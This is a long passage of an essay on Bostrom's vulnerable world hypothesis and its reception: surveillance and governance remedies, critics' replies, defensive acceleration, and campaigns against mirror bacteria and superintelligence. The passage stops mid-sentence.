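The journal *Global Policy* published the final version of Bostrom's vulnerable world paper in November 2019. In it he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He puts this down to luck rather than careful policy, and points out that people cannot put a ball back in the urn.

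Bostrom admits that the urn image is too simple. Some inventions have to come before others, and researchers often have clues about what they will find, as if the balls had textures that hinted at their colours. He also pictures a crowd of prospectors scuffling around the urn, reaching in for "gold and glory, and citations". A long run of harmless draws is some evidence that black balls are rare, but weak evidence about inventions more powerful than any before.

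### The hypothesis and its conditions

The hypothesis is that if people keep developing technology, they will at some point be able to do things that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world order changes enough. What has to change is the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's name for the present world order, which has three features:

1. Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
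2. Global governance is limited. Countries have no reliable way to solve worldwide coordination problems, least of all when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations call the world anarchic because no authority governs its states. Bostrom adds that there is some anarchy inside states too, since even well-run ones fail to prevent every murder. Societies can survive this because a murderer rarely kills many people, but they might not if murderers had much deadlier weapons.

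The threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity. The Great Depression cut world output by about 15 per cent at most, and most of the loss was recovered within a few years.

Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. The lower threshold makes the hypothesis more likely to be true, but it also weakens the case for measures that might be permanent, because people could eventually recover from many of the disasters that meet it.

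Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and does not try to prove it, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. It would be hard to refute, since it gives no date by which the danger must appear and he counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technologies. Someone could accept it and still expect the danger to be a thousand years away, in which case there would be little reason to do anything drastic now.

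### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilization, and numbers them 0, 1, 2a and 2b.

Type 0 is an accident caused by a hidden danger. His example is a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter, a possibility Rees had also discussed. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

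An accident belongs to Type 0 only if the people in charge would have gone ahead even without rivals. If the physicists of 1945 had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom would blame a resulting disaster on rivalry rather than bad luck and class it as Type 2a.

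Type 1 covers technologies that make mass destruction easy. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, governments could not have confiscated all the materials, and sooner or later people would have started destroying cities. Hundreds of people acting separately could together ruin civilization.

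A weapon can also be harder to make and still count as Type 1 if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use the year to make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he would expect civilization to end within a few years.

In a Type 2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have a strong incentive to do something enormously destructive. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. Either side might then attack just because it feared that the other was about to. Real submarines may have been less safe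 than people believed. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying that for a time the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet ones were.

In a Type 2b vulnerability, many small harms add up. In Bostrom's example, the emissions that are expected to warm the Earth by about 3°C warm it by 15 or 20°C instead. No driver or farmer could cause this alone, and each would still have a reason to keep emitting. He concedes in a note that if the climate were that sensitive to carbon dioxide, complex life might never have evolved, since the air once held about ten times as much of the gas as it does now. He suggests a more realistic version based on chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. Industry might have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed the warming.

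### What Bostrom would give up

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks a general halt to technological development looks "exceedingly unpromising". He defines technology so broadly that a complete halt would end nearly all invention everywhere, and the permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

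But this argues against something Joy never proposed, since he wanted to give up only the most dangerous parts of three fields. Bostrom accepts several limits of this kind. He would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because it could let countries make bomb material with less energy or in smaller plants, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that risk. He tells researchers not to work on biological weapons, or on any geoengineering that would let random individuals alter the climate. He also advises them to think twice before improving machines that make DNA. He would prefer a few closely monitored companies to make DNA for everyone else, and he doubts that the benefits of amateur genetic engineering, such as house plants that glow in the dark, are worth the risk.

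Bostrom has a good answer to the scientist who says that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If her work made no difference to when the discovery came, it would be a waste of time and money, and she should stop for that reason. If it does make a difference, even a month could matter. For example, a weapon might carry a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 1.2 billion people until someone develops a defence. If the weapon arrived a month later and the defence arrived on schedule, the delay would save about a million lives on average.

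Bostrom has less confidence in keeping results secret. If a journal rejects a paper as dangerous, its author can send it to another journal or post it online, and Bostrom suspects that the dispute over the bird flu papers only drew attention to them. He also recognises that the most successful attempts at secrecy might never become public, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

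Bostrom looks beyond relinquishment mainly because delay helps only if a defence eventually arrives. Even differential technological development cannot solve the problem if attack remains easier than defence however far technology advances. He therefore rejects relinquishment as a general protection but accepts it for particular technologies, so he is closer to Joy than his dismissal of a general halt suggests.

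### Why changing motives does little

An alternative to restricting technology is to shrink the apocalyptic residual, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only about 5 or 10 per cent. This is because nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, and he treats each power of ten in the number of people an attacker could kill as roughly equally likely. Killing 15 per cent of humanity would take nearly 1,200 attackers if each could kill a million people, but only two if each could kill a billion.

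A simple model reproduces his estimate. Let the number of attackers needed be equally likely to fall at any scale over k powers of ten, and start with just enough willing attackers to cause devastation anywhere in that range. If half of them change their minds, the rest will be too few only when the number needed is more than half the original number. The share of the risk that this removes is

log₁₀ 2 / k ≈ 0.30 / k

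This is 5 per cent when k is 6 and 10 per cent when k is 3. Even much larger reductions leave a good deal of the risk.

| Fall in the number of attackers | Risk removed if k = 3 | Risk removed if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 33% | 17% |
| 99% | 67% | 33% |

Bostrom thinks improving people's motives could help more when few people are able to do the damage. At first, only specialists in certain laboratories might be able to use a new technique in biology, so screening job applicants could gain a few years to prepare other measures. The United States already vets people who work with dangerous germs. But someone who fails the checks might find work in a country with looser rules, and the checks focus on access to germs, while information increasingly matters more. In a Type 2a case, the danger may come from only two or three governments, and Bostrom notes that a safe first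 strike would be much less alarming if those governments felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

When the danger comes from many small harms, nearly everyone's motives matter. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent to tempt half of them, that would prevent disaster only if the saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

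### Watching everyone

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and that no punishment would deter them. Of the world's population in 2019, one in a million came to

7.7 billion / 1,000,000 = 7,700 people

Bostrom has no data to support this proportion, and many of the 7,700 would probably never act. But if a technology were as easy to use as his hypothetical bomb, few would fail for lack of skill. If only half of them acted, there would still be 3,850 attackers, more than three times the number needed to kill 15% of the world's population if each could kill a million people.

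This is why he turns to preventive policing. But the arithmetic that makes changing motives look weak applies to the police as well. If they stopped 99 per cent of 7,700 attackers, 77 would get through. Suppose instead that they stopped each attacker with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and that a single success would be enough to devastate civilization. The chance that at least one attacker succeeded would be

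1 − 0.9999⁷⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 54 per cent

In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter 2021 version of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe accept that in the worst cases not even one person could be allowed to escape surveillance.

To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Computers interpret the pictures and sound as they arrive, and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Encryption does not protect messages, because the cameras record what people type and read.

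Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, as a reminder of how governments might use such a system. His safeguards include software that would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces until an investigation required them. People and programs would also watch the officers for abuses. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens would see an anonymous version of each suspicious recording, and the authorities would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it deserved a closer look.

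He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. For the population of 2019 the bill would be

$140 × 7.7 billion ≈ $1.08 trillion

Whether this was under 1 per cent depends on how one measures output. At market exchange rates, the world produced about $88 trillion in 2019, and the bill would have been about 1.2 per cent of that. His claim holds at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. On that measure, output was more than $130 trillion and the bill would have been about 0.8 per cent. The $140 is a price he supposes technology might reach, not an estimate of the system's cost in 2019. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

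Having everyone live as a suspect may be a bigger drawback than the expense. If the computers wrongly flagged each person just once a year, officers would examine a million innocent people for each of the 7,700 potential attackers. At five minutes a case, this would take about 360,000 full-time officers, which is affordable.

Bostrom thinks that if attacks destroyed a few great cities, many people would probably support even imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 7,700 plotters, this would mean 770,000 innocent prisoners. He also mentions milder measures, such as making only people on a list wear the tags, or barring suspects from the equipment they would need. These depend on knowing whom to suspect, and an attacker with no record might not be on any list.

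### Making governments comply

Government surveillance does not restrain governments themselves. Bostrom suspects it could even make Type 2a dangers worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states with enough control over their people to tax, conscript and persuade them. Small harms that add up may not require such close surveillance. Warming emissions build up slowly, so a government could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. Countries would still have to agree on the rules, and some would be tempted to leave the emissions cuts to others.

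For these problems he wants global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when their vital interests tempt them not to. If a safe first strike were possible, a world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary. It might also keep an arsenal in case someone cheated. Bostrom and van der Merwe identify this kind of governance with Bostrom's singleton, which could be a world government, a dominant country or a very robust system of cooperation. They do not choose among the three.

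Bostrom writes that with such governance the solution to a safe first strike is "trivial", since the authority can forbid it, but this is true only because he defines effective governance as the ability to solve problems of this kind. In 1946 the Americans and the Russians both said they wanted to control the atomic bomb, but they could not agree on an authority to do it. Von Neumann argued in 1955 that countries would have to settle their worst conflicts before they could create one. Bostrom does not explain how they might do so. He observes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough. A rival that expected a superpower to become this strong would have a reason to attack first, which is the danger the superpower was supposed to remove.

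Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone else, even if it refused because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and thinks other countries would have grounds for complaint. A democracy that valued privacy would then have to decide whether to force another democracy to give it up.

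Bostrom thinks that with both remedies in place, people could safely continue with science and technology even if the hypothesis is true. He would accept strict control over what people do to keep invention fairly free, whereas Joy wanted to restrict the inventions. But neither remedy helps much against a hidden accident (Type 0), because even perfectly coordinated leaders would go ahead with the technology. A world authority might be more careful than rival states, or it might take a bad risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom acknowledges both possibilities in a note.

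### The argument from timing

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to act if the world waited until a black ball came into view. The superpowers lived with the threat of nuclear war for decades, and both accepted that it was real. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they disarmed only in part. Countries did agree to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as he notes, but they had much less to give up.

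Surveillance might have to start even faster. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory publishes a result in *Science*, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Governments might have only days or hours to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build. He suggests that governments could develop the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused until needed.

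This argument assumes that a system built beforehand could detect the new threat. Its operators would not know what to look for until somebody had made the discovery, and a method that used only common household objects would be hard to distinguish from ordinary life. They might manage it quickly if the system already recorded everything, but then its powers would already have been in use.

Bostrom concedes that governments would be creating "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that cameras installed in every home would be hard to remove if malicious, panicked or overconfident people gained control of them. Bostrom hopes that "structured transparency" could reduce the danger. The system would need permission from several independent parties to operate, and it would show each official only what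 they needed to know. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. That is possible, but a frightened government could also take over the careful system and drop its safeguards, which would be quicker than building a new one.

### The costs he leaves unweighed

Bostrom names other drawbacks and says he has not weighed them. Surveillance could protect dictators from revolt and leave people with unpopular opinions or unusual lives nowhere to hide. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become cautious and dull. A world government would have no competitor to correct its mistakes, a weakness he had already seen in a singleton, and it would be remote from the people it governed. As benefits, he lists less crime, milder punishments, more trust and an end to wars between states.

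In a note, Bostrom considers rulers with an AI police force that could suppress any resistance and robots that could replace human workers. Such rulers might no longer need most of their people and could kill them without fear of revolt. Bostrom counts this as a special case of Type 2a, but adds that these rulers would also have less reason to kill, because they would already be secure and rich. Still, the automated policing that protects against a Type 1 technology could help create this vulnerability.

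Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but that other considerations could outweigh it. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The following example uses invented figures, none of them Bostrom's. Suppose someone sees a 10 per cent chance that a Type 1 technology will devastate civilization this century, and thinks worldwide surveillance would prevent four out of five such disasters. By her estimates, surveillance would lower the risk by 8 percentage points. If she considers lasting tyranny just as bad as devastation, she should support surveillance only if it raises the chance of tyranny by less than 8 points. She could reasonably set the limit much lower, because civilization could recover from some of the disasters Bostrom has in mind but might never escape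 a worldwide tyranny.

For now, Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology these include tracking important equipment, checking customers and laboratory staff, making it easier to report misconduct, and improving air filters and outbreak monitoring. Bostrom and van der Merwe would also license amateur genetic engineering and give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance. Most of this is close to the mix of restrictions and defences Joy had reached by 2006, and none of it requires people to wear cameras. But Bostrom warns that such measures guard against only some of the possible black balls, and perhaps only for a time.

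## How the vulnerable world hypothesis was received, 2018–2026

People began arguing about Bostrom's paper in 2018, when he put a working version on his website. It reached a much wider audience in April 2019, when he spoke about it at the TED conference in Vancouver.

### Two headlines and a conditional argument

Two headlines from that month are typical. Business Insider (2019) reported that a philosopher who had inspired Elon Musk thought mass surveillance "might be the only way to save humanity". Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, ran *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. Both include a hedge, "might" or "could", but omit that the argument depends on a black ball existing. In the paper, Bostrom weighs none of the other arguments about surveillance and world government, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He told Cherwell that the paper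 "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

Futurism dropped even the hedge and reported Bostrom as arguing that mass surveillance "will be necessary". It also quoted his line that people will eventually reach the black ball and pull it out, but left out his preceding question about what would happen if there were a black ball. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher’s newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) included the question and, despite its title, said that Bostrom was not endorsing the hypothesis as correct. In a Vox article, *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever that humans will destroy ourselves*, Piper (2018) had already discussed halting progress and worldwide surveillance as possible responses and acknowledged the difficulties of each.

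Bostrom was partly responsible for the headlines. In the summary at the top of his paper, he says that a general ability to cope with inventions that suddenly let individuals kill on a vast scale "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He then describes in detail the cameras people would wear around their necks, while saying "almost nothing about the potential downsides" because they are well known. He also talked about the necklaces at TED. Readers could reasonably take this as a proposal. Although he did not recommend surveillance, anyone who accepts his hypothesis still has to ask whether surveillance would work, so the criticisms of it matter.

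### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs, planes or computer hacking let small groups do more and more damage, as many people in the technology industry were saying. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb, but the bomb was about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

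Kelly's claim is roughly right so far. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the Alps and killed the 149 other people on board, but centuries ago an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre might have killed as many. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that disaster is close, but it is much weaker evidence against the existence of a black ball, because a single discovery can break a trend. For example, the largest conventional bombs of the Second World War held a few tons of explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons.

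In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives an example of how badly experience can mislead people about dangerous technologies. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer in 1945, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. But without relativity and nuclear physics, there is no reason to expect that pushing two lumps of metal together will destroy a city.

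Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, cheap and immensely destructive methods that would be almost impossible to govern. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out. But magnesium burns so hot that it can strip the oxygen from carbon dioxide and go on burning. Once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the deserts alight. Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how the inhabitants could be in great danger for their whole history without any evidence of it.

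He also points out that nuclear weapons are expensive because of the known methods for making the material, not because of the energy, and that a cheaper method could exist. At about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000.

One reply is that if water could freeze into something like Vonnegut's ocean-killing ice, some of it would have done so by now, since anything so simple has had billions of years to arise naturally. Nielsen answers that molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance, whereas someone who understands water can search deliberately.

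It is hard to see how anyone could settle the question. If somebody found a recipe for ruin, that would prove that one exists, but not that every civilization is bound to find one. Nielsen thinks scientists should resist the temptation to look. The record of past inventions doesn't help much either. Suppose that people have made a thousand major inventions and that each had a 0.07 per cent chance of being a black ball. The chance that they would have escaped so far is

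0.9993¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 50 per cent

and the next thousand inventions would be as risky as the last thousand. A clean record is therefore only mild evidence against a risk of this size.

Experts disagree even about the risk of nuclear war, which they have studied for decades. In a note, Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding it. Other scholars think the chance of war was always very low.

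In the urn metaphor, discovery is like drawing balls blindly. Bostrom amends it to allow for clues about a ball before it is drawn, and he joins some of the balls with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along.

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire abilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He had assumed this for most of his life, and thinks many people who work on advanced technology still assume it without having argued for it. This complaint seems fair, though it applies equally to anyone who assumes the opposite.

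### Would a stronger state be safer?

Hanson also objected to Bostrom's decision to leave out the drawbacks of stronger government. He argued that a scholar who looks for unnoticed benefits should look just as hard for unnoticed drawbacks. He cited the lawyers' saying that "bad cases make bad law", and feared that planning around extreme and unlikely disasters would likewise produce bad policy. A powerful government might also cause extreme and unlikely disasters, and nobody knows how to weigh one kind against the other. He thought people should first learn to govern better, so that they could have the benefits of stronger government without its drawbacks.

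Bostrom could answer that he deliberately left the weighing to others. He does mention one less obvious drawback in a note. Even if a surveillance system worked as intended, it might inspire other governments to build their own without the safeguards.

A further difficulty is selective enforcement. Officials who can see every offence still choose which ones to punish, and with complete records they could find something against almost anyone. Bostrom's best reply is that his argument supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as trying to start a plague. But the cameras would also record minor offences and political meetings, so the restriction would depend on the honesty of those in charge. Bostrom also describes these acts as condemned by a country's most powerful groups too, which leaves out dangerous work that a government secretly approves, as the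 Soviet government approved Biopreparat.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022) had the danger from the state as its main theme. Maxwell Tabarrok wrote the essay for a contest that invited criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He accepted for the sake of argument that there are black balls in the urn, but argued that a government able to watch everyone would not have to prevent pandemics to stay rich and powerful, and might start them for its own ends. He also noted that almost every country has farm subsidies, which economists have long known are wasteful, because they benefit a small, well-organised group. Since governments give in to farmers, he doubted that they would steer technology wisely, even if they knew which inventions were dangerous. He preferred to leave such decisions to individuals and competing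 institutions, whose mistakes others could offset.

The history of germ weapons supports Tabarrok's fear of the state, but governments also wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, in a campaign that both the United States and the Soviet Union supported, and phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His alternative is also exposed to the unilateralist's curse, since the most reckless person would decide for everybody. Competitors couldn't learn from a fatal mistake the way they learn from a failed company.

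Tabarrok also argued for inventing faster, because people would then be more likely to find the antidote to a dangerous technology in time. For example, a technology for remaking a planet's atmosphere would be less dangerous if people had already settled other planets. Bostrom gives the case for speed some support in a note on what he calls the "bleeding world hypothesis". Someone who cares mainly about people now alive may think that waiting does more harm than the inventions would, since many of those people will die of old age during any delay.

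But people have to make and distribute an antidote as well as invent it. Suppose that somebody releases a new germ on the day that scientists discover the vaccine. If 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every three days, then after 60 days it will be

100 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million

Faster science helps only if protection reaches people before the danger does. A germ spreads by itself, so it would already be reaching people when a vaccine factory had hardly started work.

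Nielsen took surveillance seriously without accepting Bostrom's version of it. He asked whether anyone could design a system that would catch preparations for mass destruction and still leave people at least as free as they are today. He called this "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provably" to mean very strong guarantees, not necessarily mathematical proofs. He noted that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. Surveillance agencies have usually had little outside oversight and no competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He found this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements.

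The comparison with Apple is less encouraging than it looks. A system to stop every attacker would need police and could not let anyone leave, whereas Apple cannot arrest anybody and its customers can buy another phone. Nielsen's suggestions about oversight would still be useful for narrower systems, such as those that check who is ordering DNA.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, argued that a small and unrepresentative group had shaped the field around its own values, including enthusiasm for advanced technology and for an enormous future population. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic decisions. They cited the surveillance discussed in Bostrom's paper as an example of a dangerous remedy, since an authoritarian state could take it over. Defenders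 of Bostrom's paper replied that he analyses the remedy without recommending it.

The defenders are right about the paper, but that does not answer the main complaint. The case for surveillance depends on how many people want to destroy civilization, how easily they could do it, and how bad a lasting tyranny would be. Bostrom guessed at the first two and left the third open. His answers may be reasonable, but people who would have to live under the surveillance might give quite different ones.

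Democratic control of a technology is difficult if the evidence of its danger is too dangerous to share. In Bostrom's story about bombs made from glass, metal and a battery, President Roosevelt tries to ban nuclear physics without being able to say why. The government closes university physics departments, and the physicists it has shut out guess at the secret until some of them work it out.

A real dispute of this kind arose in 1979, when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The US Department of Energy went to court to stop it and failed. The article's author, Howard Morland, objected to "the power of a few designated 'experts' to declare some topics off-limits", because he thought it let the nuclear establishment go unchallenged. He had a point about accountability, but publishing such details would be reckless if readers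 could make the weapon at home. A possible compromise is to show the evidence in confidence to elected representatives or citizens chosen by lot. Bostrom suggested something similar for reviewing suspicious recordings, but not for deciding whether to build the surveillance system.

Nielsen was also uneasy that nearly everyone in this debate wanted to solve the problems of technology with more technology, such as cameras, vaccines or missile shields, because each solution gives more power to the people who know how to build it.

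### Collapse without a black ball

The risk researcher David Manheim argued in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that civilization could collapse without any single fatal invention. As societies develop, they connect their systems more closely and depend on them more. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but together the steps may leave a civilization so fragile that a failure in one part brings down the rest. Manheim thought this might be inevitable, and he treated it as a special case of Bostrom's vulnerable world.

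Suppose that ten regions each make their own fertiliser, and that each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of losing its supply. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

which is practically zero. If all ten buy from one cheaper supplier with the same 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all ten lose their fertiliser is 1 per cent. Every region has saved money, and nobody has invented anything dangerous.

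Bostrom's remedies don't fit this case well. Police have no plotter to arrest. A world authority could order countries to keep spare capacity, but if everyone came to depend on the authority, it could become another single point of failure. Relinquishment doesn't fit either, because there is no particular technology to give up.

Manheim's mechanism is real, but there is little evidence for collapse on the scale he describes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded flights around the world, but most services were back within days. Close connections can also help people recover, since a region that loses its harvest can buy food from elsewhere. It is unclear whether fragility grows faster than the ability to repair damage, and the answer may differ for food, electricity and software.

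### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a rival programme in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, though he said the "d" could also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, preferably ones that need no central authority. Kurzweil had made a similar case for defences in 2000, but Buterin gave more attention to who would control them.

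He wanted defensive technology such as cleaner indoor air, better tests and faster vaccines against germs, and sturdier supplies of food and power against larger physical dangers. He also wanted software that is much harder to break into, and tools that help people judge what is true without appointing a censor. He thought places that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example. If he was right, defensive technology would protect people from governments as well as terrorists, which Bostrom's cameras would not.

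Buterin and Bostrom agree a good deal about the order of inventions, but Nielsen pointed out that neither explains how to make safety profitable. For instance, an air filter might cost an office $1,000 and save it $400 in sick leave, while sparing people outside the office another $2,000 in illness. The total benefit exceeds the cost, but the office would lose $600 by buying the filter. A government subsidy of a little over $600 would make it worth buying. Nielsen also suggested taxing companies for the harm their technology does to others. Both measures need a government that can collect taxes and measure harm, so defensive acceleration depends somewhat more on central control than it seems to.

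Defence can cost more than attack and still close a vulnerability, which in Bostrom's terms happens once it becomes "reasonably affordable" to prevent unacceptable damage. Defenders are so much richer than a small group of attackers that they can often afford to spend far more. Tabarrok suggested that a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose, but this standard is too strict for a germ that spreads by itself. If a release cost $10,000 and infected a billion people, the attacker would have spent a thousandth of a cent on each, and no vaccine could be that cheap. But a $1 dose for everyone alive would cost about $8 billion, less than a hundredth of one per cent of what the world produces in a year.

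Defensive acceleration fails where no affordable defence exists. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen, no filter or software would save a city, and people could protect themselves only by abandoning cities or stopping the bomb-makers. Bostrom thinks it possible that attack will keep its advantage however far technology advances. If so, faster defensive research would only bring people sooner to the point where research could no longer help, and they would have to control materials, knowledge or one another. Defensive acceleration also does little to prevent accidents caused by hidden risks, and, as Joy warned, some defensive research teaches people how to attack.

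Nobody knows how many dangers are of this kind. Germs probably are not, since clean air and protective masks work against many diseases, including new ones. This is a good reason to start with Buterin's defences, which would be useful even if Bostrom's hypothesis is false. A worldwide surveillance system would be much harder to justify in that case.

Buterin proposed other measures besides defence in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He wanted those who use, deploy or develop artificial intelligence to be legally liable for the harm it does. If that was not enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would keep working only if three international bodies approved every week, and the approval would cover all such chips or none, so that the bodies could not favour one company or country.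 This moratorium would need the kind of central control that Buterin had hoped to avoid. Rival governments would have to agree to it before the emergency, and in 1946 they failed to agree on how to control uranium. Even if they did agree, the pause would help only if it was long enough to develop a defence.

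## Calls to forgo mirror bacteria and superintelligence, 2023–2026

Joy wanted people to give up dangerous technologies before anyone had built them, and two recent campaigns ask for the same thing. A group of biologists wants no one to make mirror bacteria, which would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. A larger and less united group wants to prevent or delay superintelligent AI. The biologists have the easier task, because hardly anyone stands to make money from mirror bacteria.

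### Bacteria built from mirror-image molecules

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the reversed form of every such molecule. It could not evolve from existing life, because all of these molecules would have to reverse at once. Nobody yet knows how to build one.

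In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror bacteria. They thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*. Some of the group had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious.

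Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or not at all. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microscopic predators might not eat it. It could still feed, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and fatally infect a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Drexler had feared something similar from runaway nanomachines, but there is less doubt that a mirror bacterium could work, because ordinary bacteria do.

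Adamala and colleagues considered a mirror bacterium that needs an artificial nutrient, an equivalent of Asilomar's weakened bacteria. They rejected it because the bacterium might evolve to live without the nutrient, or staff might make a mistake. Once it existed, other people could also remove its safeguards fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could protect the whole living world this way.

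The authors also saw little to lose by holding back. Mirror-image molecules may make long-lasting drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a mirror bacterium. This makes it much easier than in most of Joy's examples to argue that the expected harm outweighs the lost benefits. Suppose that the chance of a mirror bacterium killing everyone were only one in a million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the expected loss would be

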